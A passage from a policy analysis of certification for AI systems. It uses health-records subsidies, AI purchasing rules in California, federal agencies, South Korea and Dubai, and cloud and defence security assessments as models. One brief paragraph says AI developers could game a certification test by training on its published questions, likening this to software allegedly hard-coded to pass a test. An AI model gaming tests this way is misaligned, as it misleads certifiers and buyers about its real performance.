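The evidence that the payments worked is weaker for doctors. Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues found that the payments had little effect on whether doctors adopted electronic records, as Medical Xpress (2015) reports. Based on their models, they suggested that most doctors copied their peers or responded to mandates. Adler-Milstein and Jha offered two possible reasons for the contrast with hospitals: hospitals have staff who can deal with a complicated incentive scheme, and in 2009 the software for doctors' offices was less mature than hospital software.

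### What the certificate missed

HITECH was supposed to improve care and reduce its cost, but it paid for activities such as adopting secure email and counting messages. The scheme was often called a "check the box" exercise, a description repeated in *The digital divide*. Many of the required activities did not fit the way doctors and nurses worked, and no payment depended on better results for patients. The scheme also did little to spread more advanced functions or to get hospitals to exchange data. In 2023, when 96% of hospitals had certified record systems, ONC was still reporting barriers to exchanging records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *96% of US hospitals have EHRs, but barriers remain to interoperability*.

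Research on whether electronic records improved care is mixed. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* reports that most studies found benefits, such as fewer complications and fewer unnecessary tests. But one found no effect on quality or cost, and another found that costs rose.

Certifiers could also miss software that did not meet the criteria. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest suppliers of records software, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The government alleged that the company had typed into its software only the 16 drug codes used in the certification test, instead of making the software retrieve any code from a complete database. It also alleged that the software did not reliably record some orders for scans, did not properly check for dangerous drug interactions in some situations, and did not let customers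 move their data to another supplier. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

If the full database had contained 10,000 codes, testing a single code drawn at random on the day would have exposed the alleged trick 99.8% of the time. AI developers could cheat in a similar way by training a model on the questions in a published test. A certifier should therefore keep some of its questions secret, replace them often, and test the version that customers use.

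eClinicalWorks was exposed by Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, rather than by the certifier. He sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement. The False Claims Act allowed this because the allegedly false certificate had led customers to claim federal money. Subsidies may therefore give people who discover a false certificate a strong financial reason to report it, an advantage over most other rewards for certification. For a company large enough to pay $155 million, even a 1% chance of exposure would have an expected cost of $1.55 million, more than the $1.2 million that a lenient audit was worth in the first section's example.

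The settlement also required eClinicalWorks to hire an outside organisation to review its quality controls and report to the HHS inspector general twice a year. Customers could get updated software for free or have their data transferred to another supplier without a penalty. The transfer option mattered because a hospital that cannot move its records has to keep using bad software.

### How the rules changed, and the label for AI

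Congress addressed some of these problems in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act prohibited developers and health-care providers from unreasonably blocking the exchange of records, and required developers of certified software to test it in real use. ONC's later *HTI-1 Final Rule* required developers to report measurements of how their software was used in care.

The same rule extended certification to AI. Since January 2025, developers of certified records software that includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers also have to manage those risks. A tool that performs badly can still comply if its developer reports this honestly.

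Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. The original proposal would have removed 34, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC argued that doctors and nurses rarely opened the AI labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already covered algorithm safety. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

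Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the labels, but argues that the labels were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. This is the stronger argument, because a purchasing committee, unlike a nurse, can choose another supplier. Many commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Many of the tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reviews of medical devices. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, although a small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get it.

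ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the new rule, calls the certification programme voluntary, but a developer without certification will struggle to find hospital customers because several Medicare payment programmes require providers to use certified records. Hospitals will still need certified software after 28 December, but certification will no longer require developers to provide the AI labels. A government that ties payments to a certificate can therefore weaken the certificate's requirements later without changing the payments.

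### Health insurers and cleared AI

Some health-care payments already depend on regulatory approval of an AI product. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using Viz.ai software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The payment was temporary, and Medicare required both FDA authorisation and evidence that the software substantially improved care. Since 2020, Germany's public health insurers have had to pay for health apps on an official list, whether or not the apps use AI. Each app needs a CE mark, and its developer must show that it benefits patients, though the app can join the list provisionally while the developer gathers the evidence.

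Unlike HITECH, both schemes require evidence of benefit as well as a regulator's approval. They also pay for medical products that are useful in their own right, so they don't show how to reward a developer of general-purpose AI for passing an audit of its safety controls.

### Paying the buyer or the developer

HITECH paid buyers because many hospitals were slow to adopt electronic records at all. Many businesses already buy AI without a subsidy, so paying them to use certified AI could waste even more money on purchases they would have made anyway. A government could avoid much of this waste by paying only the extra cost of certification. If a clinic can buy an uncertified tool for $50,000 or a certified one for $55,000, a $5,000 payment removes the difference in price.

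The government could instead help the developer pay for its audit. For the company in the first section's example, an audit cost $100,000 more than it was worth. A tax credit for 20% of the $600,000 audit fee would save the company $120,000, enough to make the audit worthwhile. But an ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to a start-up with no taxable profit, so the government would have to pay such companies in cash.

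Payments to buyers could have the same effect. Suppose the company has 20 customers, and each would pay $7,000 more for a certified product because the government refunds the difference. Passing the audit would then be worth $140,000 more to the company. With a 20% chance of failure, taking the audit would be worth $112,000 more on average. Taxpayers would owe nothing if the company failed, whereas a tax credit on the fee would cost them $120,000 either way. But the payments would also make a lenient auditor, one certain to pass the company, worth $28,000 more to it, and the government might have to renew them every year.

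Paying the developer is better when the price of an audit is the main obstacle, and paying the buyer is better when customers are reluctant to choose certified products. In either case, the state should pay only if the developer uses an auditor it has checked.

### Paying for a certificate or for results

Paying for results is an alternative to HITECH's box-ticking, but its effect depends heavily on which results are rewarded. In a six-state pilot called WISeR, Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. It pays the AI companies partly from the money saved when they deny requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). These figures do not prove that the payments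 caused the mistakes, but a company that earns more from denials has little financial reason to correct them.

Medicare checked the companies' work and sent compliance demands to four of the six within three months. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A government that pays for results should routinely publish what its checks find.

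Results are most useful for detecting faults that appear often. A hospital can discover within months whether a sepsis alert misses too many patients. But an AI system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 95% chance of causing none in five years, so it will probably look safe after that time. For such rare risks, a government has to pay for evidence about tests and safeguards, even though companies may treat these as formalities.

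For everyday tools, the government could pay half the incentive when a product is certified and the rest a year later, if an independent test finds that the version in use still performs as promised. This would give developers a reason to maintain their products, and would have made a trick like the one alleged against eClinicalWorks less profitable.

### When to replace rewards with penalties

HITECH began with rewards in 2011 and added penalties in 2015. This order made sense because a penalty in 2011 would have punished the many hospitals that had not had time to buy and install a system. By 2015 most hospitals had one, so a reward would have gone mainly to those that had already adopted. Announcing the penalties in advance also gave hospitals a reason to start early.

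A government could follow the same order for AI, but the start of penalties should depend on the supply of certified products as well as on a date. If only two suppliers have passed when the penalties begin, they can raise their prices, and customers may have to overpay or lose public money. A shortage of certifiers can delay certification for years, as it has for European medical devices. Small clinics may need longer than hospitals, since doctors' offices lagged behind under HITECH even with the payments.

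### Whether the money was well spent

HITECH's supporters can point to a measured effect on behaviour, which few other schemes for promoting certification have. Adler-Milstein argued that governments should use such incentives more widely where markets fail. According to Gnagey (2017), in *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, she also said that the spending might not yet feel worthwhile, given the many problems with electronic records, but would within a decade. Nearly every hospital now has certified records, and improving a system that everyone has is easier than starting with paper.

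Critics can reply that the payments persuaded hospitals to buy systems before anyone had made sure the systems could work together. Once a hospital has trained its staff and stored its records in one company's software, switching is expensive. A subsidy for certified AI could similarly lock customers into the first products to pass, and developers would have less reason to exceed the standard. ONC also argues that fewer certification requirements will let more developers compete, which is plausible because a large company can spread the cost over far more customers than a small one can.

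Any limit on who can receive the money may leave some organisations behind. Adler-Milstein regretted that the hospitals HITECH excluded had fallen well behind the rest. For AI, a government with a limited budget could instead exclude large, profitable companies, because they can pay for certified products themselves. It could also reduce windfalls by paying only for new certificates, but companies that expected the scheme would delay certification until it began. Paying everyone who qualifies, but less each year, would reward companies for acting early and let the government stop paying once certification is normal.

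The strongest reason for caution is that standards for AI are less settled than those for health records were in 2009. Examiners could check records software against a list of functions. Until certifiers have equally clear tests for AI, a government would do better to subsidise a few hundred certificates, retest a random sample of the products and publish the failure rate before spending billions.

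## Purchasing rules written for AI: California, Washington, South Korea and Dubai

A government can promote certification without a subsidy by preferring to buy AI from suppliers whose systems have passed an outside check. Few purchasing rules written for AI do this. South Korea gives priority to verified systems in some sensitive uses. California plans to ask sellers for signed statements about their own safeguards. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, reserves the right to test the models it buys. Dubai requires a certificate, but it covers the company's business rather than the safety of its products.

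| Rule | What the seller must show | Who checks | If the seller falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's contract terms since 2025 | Whether it will supply generative AI or rely on it for important work | The buying agency assesses the risk | The state may reject the bid |
| California's Executive Order N-5-26 | Its policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights | Nobody, unless the state adds a check | Not yet decided |
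| GSA's AI clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, and statements from subcontractors | The government may test the model | The government may suspend use |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Verification or certification, for high-impact uses | A certifier | It loses priority but can still sell |
| Dubai AI Seal | That it is a genuine AI business | A government centre | It gets no government AI work |

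### California: certifications without a certifier

Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on 30 March. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes". Companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against at least three problems:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
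- models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

These "certifications" would be vendor attestations, because no outside body would have to check them. The list omits the catastrophic risks that California's frontier law addresses, though the departments were free to add them. The law firm Wiley points out in *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) that the certifications could apply to companies that do not sell AI. They would not affect contracts already signed, according to a guide from another law firm, Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

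More than four months after the deadline, there is no public sign that any state contract uses these certifications. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, refers to the March order but does not mention any certification adopted under it. Officials only had to give Newsom their recommendations by 28 July, and he had no duty to accept them. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), the legal adviser Cat Casey had predicted that the new standards would control access to the state's market from that date.

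California's contracts already contained some AI terms. Under the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), bidders must disclose whether they will supply generative AI, or use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract. The buying agency's chief information officer then assesses the risk, and the state can add special terms or reject the bid. The California Department of Technology has a separate risk assessment form for chatbots and other office tools. The state's own staff do these checks, and they depend on bidders to disclose the AI.

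California's own departments show how unreliable self-reporting can be. In 2025 officials reported that the state used no high-risk AI systems. A year later they found six, including some they should have reported the first time, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Bidders have more reason to underreport than the departments did, because an honest answer could lose them a contract.

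A company that makes a false attestation could face claims for fraud or false statements in government contracting, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Suppose a false statement wins a contract worth $1 million in profit, and exposure would leave the company $4 million worse off than if it had never bid. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Exposure is also unlikely if the statement is vague. For example, a company can truthfully attest to having a policy on bias even if the policy is a page long and nobody follows it. The state could make attestations more useful by asking for verifiable facts, such as the date of the last bias test, who ran it and what it found.

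Attestations may also reduce demand for audits. In the first section's example, a certificate worth $2 million to the company was not quite enough to make a strict audit worthwhile. A purchasing rule could make up the difference by bringing certified companies extra public business, but not if companies can win the same contracts with a signed statement.

The March order's section on disqualifying contractors asked officials to recommend ways to avoid contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A court's finding is better evidence than a company's account of itself because it is much harder to dispute. But it comes only after the harm, and a company can avoid it by settling, as eClinicalWorks did over its records software.

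Newsom has since turned towards independent checks. His September order moved the deadline for the state's IVO criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027, and required officials to complete the main work on the auditor register by December 2027. He also asked whether large developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories. The resulting report, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Most of this would require legislation. In the meantime, the state could test the idea on a smaller scale through its purchasing rules, by asking sellers of high-risk systems for an IVO's report once the first IVOs are ready.

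### Washington: a right to test, but no outside audit

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before relying on it and to assess its likely effects. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, but the reviewer can belong to the same agency. M-25-22, issued the same day, directs agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and favour American AI when they buy AI. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), repeated the preference for American AI. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, applies President Trump's order against "woke AI" to purchases of large language models.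 Sellers can meet most of its requirements with documents, such as a description of the model and a policy on acceptable use. None of the three memoranda requires an audit by an outside body.

GSA's clause puts more specific duties into contracts. GSA issued it in late September as a deviation from its normal regulations, which let officials use it at once, and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the contractor must:

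- use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity
- ensure that the model acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- tell the government within seven days of any material change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the model less truthful

The contractor must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. To demonstrate compliance, it passes the terms on to its subcontractors, collects attestations from them and documents how it vetted them. All of this evidence comes from the contractor or its subcontractors.

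The government's own powers are more promising. It may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. Automated tests can find common faults cheaply. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 5,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of finding at least one such answer. But the tests cannot show whether the developer followed its own release rules or has hidden a security breach, because checking either requires access to records and staff.

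The clause also gives the government a right to test but doesn't require anyone to use it. An agency that likes a product and needs it soon may never test it. GSA could test each widely used model once on behalf of every agency, repeat the test after each change that a contractor reports, and publish the results, which would also inform private customers. The seven-day notice would help GSA know when to retest, although the contractor decides which changes are material enough to report.

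### South Korea: priority for verified systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, connects purchasing to outside checks more directly. Under Article 30, public bodies seeking products or services that use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to ones whose AI has been verified or certified. High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as medical devices, hiring, loans, energy supply and decisions about public services, so an ordinary office chatbot would not normally qualify.

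The act makes certification voluntary and does not create a state certifier. It lets the Ministry of Science and ICT support certification with guidelines, research, equipment, training and help for small companies. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, already offered a certificate of AI trustworthiness before the act took effect.

A separate article gives similar priority to products whose suppliers have assessed how the products affect people's basic rights. Suppliers can do this assessment themselves, so a buyer may treat a self-assessment as equal to an outside certificate. The government could prevent this by giving the certificate more weight.

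"Priority consideration" is also vague. Suppose a company bids each year for contracts that would earn it $2 million. If public bodies use certification only to break ties, and this changes the result for 2% of that business, the certificate is worth $40,000 a year. If certified bidders get extra points that change the result for 10%, it is worth $200,000. The company in the first section's example already valued a certificate at $2 million for other reasons, but would apply for a strict audit only if the certificate were worth a little over $125,000 more. The extra points would be enough to persuade it, but a tie-break would not. It is not yet clear how South Korean buyers apply the priority, or whether it has decided any contract.

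As long as few suppliers have certificates, preferring certified products is safer than requiring them, because a hospital can still choose a much better uncertified product. A government could require certificates later.

### Dubai: a compulsory seal for the company

Dubai has a strict purchasing rule, but the certificate it requires is much weaker. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a government body, announced the Dubai AI Seal in January 2025 and said that government entities would contract only with AI companies that hold it. The seal is free and open to companies licensed in Dubai. It places each company in one of six tiers, based largely on its AI activity and its contribution to the local economy.

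The seal may help officials tell real AI companies from those that have only added "AI" to their marketing, but the announced scheme does not include tests of a company's models or an audit of its safety controls. A well-staffed company with important local clients could therefore earn a high tier while selling a dangerous product. The licence requirement also gives foreign companies a reason to open an office in Dubai, which suggests the seal is meant to promote economic development as much as trust.

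Dubai's purchasing condition could still support safety later. If companies already need the seal to win government work, the centre could add a test or an accredited certificate to the requirements for selling high-risk systems. Until then, private customers who see the seal may assume that someone has examined the product.

### The case for purchasing power

Purchasing rules can take effect quickly. GSA published its first draft in March 2026, took two rounds of public comment and had a mandatory clause in October, about seven months later. Illinois companies do not need their first audit until 2028, a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Governments can also change a contract clause without asking a legislature. But California's order, which was meant to produce recommendations in four months, has so far changed little that outsiders can see.

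The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, but its March 2026 proposals would let states keep control over their own AI purchases. Ropes & Gray therefore expects state purchasing rules to survive federal challenges more easily than general regulation.

Supporters also argue that governments do not need a new regulator, because they already employ people to run tenders and enforce contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes purchasing as the first line of defence for responsible public-sector AI. But contracting staff mostly know about price, delivery and law, and few can judge a company's explanation of how it limits bias in a model. They can much more easily confirm that a certificate is valid, covers the right product and comes from an accredited certifier. The case for doing without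 a new regulator is therefore much stronger for certificates than for attestations, provided that someone else supervises the certifiers.

The largest potential benefit is spillover to private buyers. A developer that improves its safeguards to win a public contract will often sell the same model to everyone, since maintaining two versions is expensive. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal, expected California's terms to influence companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. The law firm Ropes & Gray made a similar prediction and added that large companies might put the requirements into their own contracts, while small ones might use compliance as a credential. These are forecasts, and law firms earn money by helping companies prepare for new rules. Spillover is plausible when the state demands a change to the product or a certificate that other customers can see, but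 much less so when it only requires a private statement for its contract files.

### Why a public contract may not be enough

Purchasing rules have little influence over a company that hardly needs the government's business. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual sales, makes 1% of those sales to one state, and earns a 40% profit on them. Its profit from the state is $80 million a year. The developer would probably pay a few million dollars for an audit to keep that business, but would not delay a major new model if the delay cost $500 million. A developer with no government sales would lose nothing by refusing to comply. California's November recommendations would avoid this problem by applying to companies whether or not they sell to the state.

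Discounts make the government's business less valuable to the seller. On 27 October GSA expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off their usage of Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). If a company sells $100 worth of AI that costs it $50 to provide, a 40% discount cuts its profit from $50 to $10. The company may accept this because public customers bring prestige or future sales, but it has less to lose if the government threatens to leave over an expensive audit. A government that cares about verification could accept a smaller discount in exchange for verification.

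Public buyers have more influence over specialised products. Police forces buy a large share of facial-recognition systems made for investigations, and public bodies are almost the only customers for software used to decide who receives welfare benefits. Suppliers cannot easily replace these customers with private ones. A government would therefore do better to begin with these products than with general-purpose chatbots, especially since errors in policing and welfare software can deprive people of their liberty or income.

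Purchasing rules can also favour large companies. If preparing the paperwork for a tender costs $20,000, that is 20% of a $100,000 contract but only 0.2% of a $10 million one. Required outside assessment costs far more. In August 2026 PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, urged GSA to phase in its clause and reduce compliance burdens. It also said some duties on the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unworkable. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections, including that the clause could exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

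GSA addressed some of these complaints. Contractors no longer have to pass foreign-control requirements down to developers of fully open models, and subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data. GSA also set a cap of 25% of the order on a contractor's liability for the cost of removing its AI after a termination for cause. Governments could help small suppliers further by letting them reuse one certificate in every tender, and by accepting the model developer's certificate for the parts of a product that the supplier did not build.

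Sellers may also find it hard to satisfy both California and the federal government. California would ask them to explain how they reduce harmful bias, while federal policy warns against building "ideological bias" into models. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, expects companies to struggle to certify bias controls that satisfy California without attracting federal scrutiny. The two demands are compatible in principle, because a company can reduce a hiring tool's error rate for one group without giving the tool a political opinion. But officials can interpret terms such as "harmful bias" and "ideological" to suit their politics.

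Drafts of the General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause required models to follow the "unbiased AI principles" in Trump's order. GSA removed the list of principles and most references to them from the final version, but contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

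### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far such pressure can go. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a legal term for the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Akin Gump notes that officials had previously used the label only for companies associated with hostile nations, and that Anthropic was the first American company to receive it. Defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products in their military work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

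Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the government was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon argued that the armed forces must be able to use what they buy for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier that could restrict its product during an operation was itself a risk.

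Each side had a reasonable point. A military buyer needs to know that its tools will work in an emergency, and elected governments, not companies, normally decide how to fight. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by ending its own contract and buying from someone else. The label also pressured other companies to drop Claude, even though the dispute was about terms of use, not a known security flaw in the model.

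Anthropic sued, and by early April US District Judge Rita Lin had barred the Pentagon and other agencies from implementing the label or Trump's order. In a parallel case later that month, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. The wider government's position had changed by October, when GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Federal agencies were offered a 40% discount on Claude within eight months of being ordered to abandon it.

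The same disagreement affected GSA's clause. An early draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", similar to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. GSA had dropped that licence by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

California responded in its March order. If the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, the state's chief information security officer must review the decision. If the officer finds it improper, the purchasing departments will issue guidance so that state agencies can "easily procure from that company". Casey saw this as California using purchasing to bring back a supplier after the Pentagon had used it to shut that supplier out. Newsom's office also presented the order in political terms in *As Trump rolls back protections,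 Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, which accused the Trump administration of trying to make companies violate their users' rights.

The provision may matter less than it appears to. It covers "new" designations, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a month before Newsom signed it. The federal measures also restricted federal agencies and military contractors, so California's departments could probably have kept buying Claude without it. Akin Gump adds that a state that acts against a federal security decision may invite a legal challenge. The official who would decide whether a designation was improper also works for Newsom, who was in a public dispute with the administration that designated Anthropic.

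Independent certification would make it harder to exclude suppliers for political reasons, but only if the law gives the certificate some weight. The law could require officials who want to exclude a certified supplier to identify the published requirement it failed, give written reasons and defend them before a judge within weeks. Classified evidence might justify keeping some of those reasons secret, but a judge could still see them. The same procedure should apply when officials want to favour a supplier that has failed its audit.

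## Cloud and defence suppliers: outside assessment as a condition of sale

Governments have more experience requiring outside checks for cybersecurity than for AI. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that hold sensitive military information. Britain's Cyber Essentials certifies that an organisation has basic defences against common attacks, and some central government contracts have required it since 2014. FedRAMP has recently become much faster. The Pentagon suspended its main requirement for outside checks four months before it was due to begin.

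| | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses** | A firm on FedRAMP's list | An authorised firm, or for now often the contractor itself | A certification body |
| **Who approves the assessor** | A2LA, a private accreditor, then FedRAMP | The Cyber AB, a private body working for the Pentagon | IASME, a company working for the National Cyber Security Centre |
| **Who pays** | The cloud provider | The contractor | The organisation seeking the certificate |
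| **How long a pass lasts** | No fixed end, but usually an assessment every year | Three years, with a signed statement every year | One year |
| **Cost** | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars | About $105,000 over three years for a small firm | £320–600 before tax for the basic certificate in 2025 |

### How FedRAMP supervises its assessors

FedRAMP is much stricter with its assessors than California will be with the AI auditors on its register. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) introduced in June, an assessor must pass a surveillance check by A2LA every year and a full reassessment every two years. Assessors must not assess a service within two years of advising on it. FedRAMP can revoke an assessor's recognition, and a second revocation is permanent. But cloud providers still choose and pay their assessors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

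Assessors must also complete at least two assessments every two years. When FedRAMP consulted on this rule, some firms said they had paid for accreditation only to sell advice. The number of accredited firms can therefore overstate how many assessments the market can deliver. The work is also concentrated. Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, had assessed 200 cloud services by May (Lagonsin, 2026, *Schellman first to assess 200 FedRAMP cloud services*). FedRAMP would find it hard to remove a firm with that many clients from its list.

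The assessments are fairly demanding. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine security measures at a technical level, not "simply review documentation or screenshots". If a provider says that its firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor must confirm that the firewall is configured correctly and actually blocks that traffic. TÜV Rheinland did nothing comparable with PIP's breast implants. The provider must then include the assessor's results in the package that agencies see, without changing their meaning.

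FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorisations in the year to September 2025 and cleared its backlog. By late November 2026 it listed 557 certified services. Nobody has a good estimate of what an authorisation costs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*.

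Agencies do not always follow the rules either. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that their use of FedRAMP authorisations grew by 60% between 2019 and 2023, but some still used services without one. The White House's budget office had not fully acted on GAO's earlier advice to monitor this. Suppliers have less reason to pay for certification if agencies will buy uncertified services.

A government also has to decide when a supplier needs its certificate. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that cloud companies could win its contracts without already being certified (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). Suppose certification costs $500,000 and a company has a 20% chance of winning a contract worth $1 million in profit. If it has to certify before bidding, it loses $300,000 on average, so it doesn't bid. If it can certify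 after winning, it makes $500,000. But the agency may then have to wait for its chosen supplier to pass, or start again if the supplier fails. For AI, where few companies have certificates, the delay is probably worth accepting to get more bidders.

### CMMC: from self-assessment to outside checks and back

Since the end of 2017, defence contractors holding certain sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying required controls, including strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

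Self-assessments can be very unreliable. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had defrauded the government.

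The Pentagon responded with CMMC, whose first version, published in 2020, would have required an outside assessment of almost every contractor. After complaints about cost, the Pentagon cut the scheme back in 2021. Contractors with only basic contract information could assess themselves, most of those with more sensitive information would need an outside assessor, and government staff would assess the few at the highest level. The requirements were to be phased in, starting with self-assessments in November 2025. Outside assessments were to become compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026.

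There were far too few assessors. In its 2024 rule the Pentagon estimated that 76,598 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment, and that 56,689 of them (74%) were small. In May 2026 there were only around 100 assessors, and experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). If the 100 are firms, as seems likely, each would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one per working day, to cover every company once every three years. At 50 assessments per firm a year, a single round would take about 15 years. The phased start would have spread out the demand, but not nearly enough.

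The cost also falls heavily on small suppliers. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment and the yearly statements would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. A machine shop that sells $500,000 of parts to defence customers each year and keeps 10% as profit would earn $150,000 over that period and spend 70% of it on certification. The estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors already had to meet them.

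In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments and began a 60-day review (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). It acted after concerns about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit's *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (2026). The security requirements and self-assessments remain in force (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). In October the Pentagon's task force outlined some short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). For now, the Pentagon is again relying heavily on contractors' own statements that they comply, the practice that led it to create CMMC.

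There is little reason to think those statements have become reliable. Two August surveys, by the security companies Kiteworks and CyberSheath, found that contractors were growing more confident about compliance while their ability to prove it lagged behind (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). Both companies sell to worried contractors, so they benefit from such findings. The pause has not ended demand for certificates. In a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Some may expect the requirement to return, and others may have customers who want the certificate.

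The pause also hurt assessors, who had hired and trained staff for assessments that the Pentagon then postponed. In December a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). Whatever the court decides, the pause will make investors more cautious about AI auditing firms whose business depends on a future mandate. Illinois is partly protected from this problem because the date for its AI audits is set by a statute that officials cannot suspend on their own.

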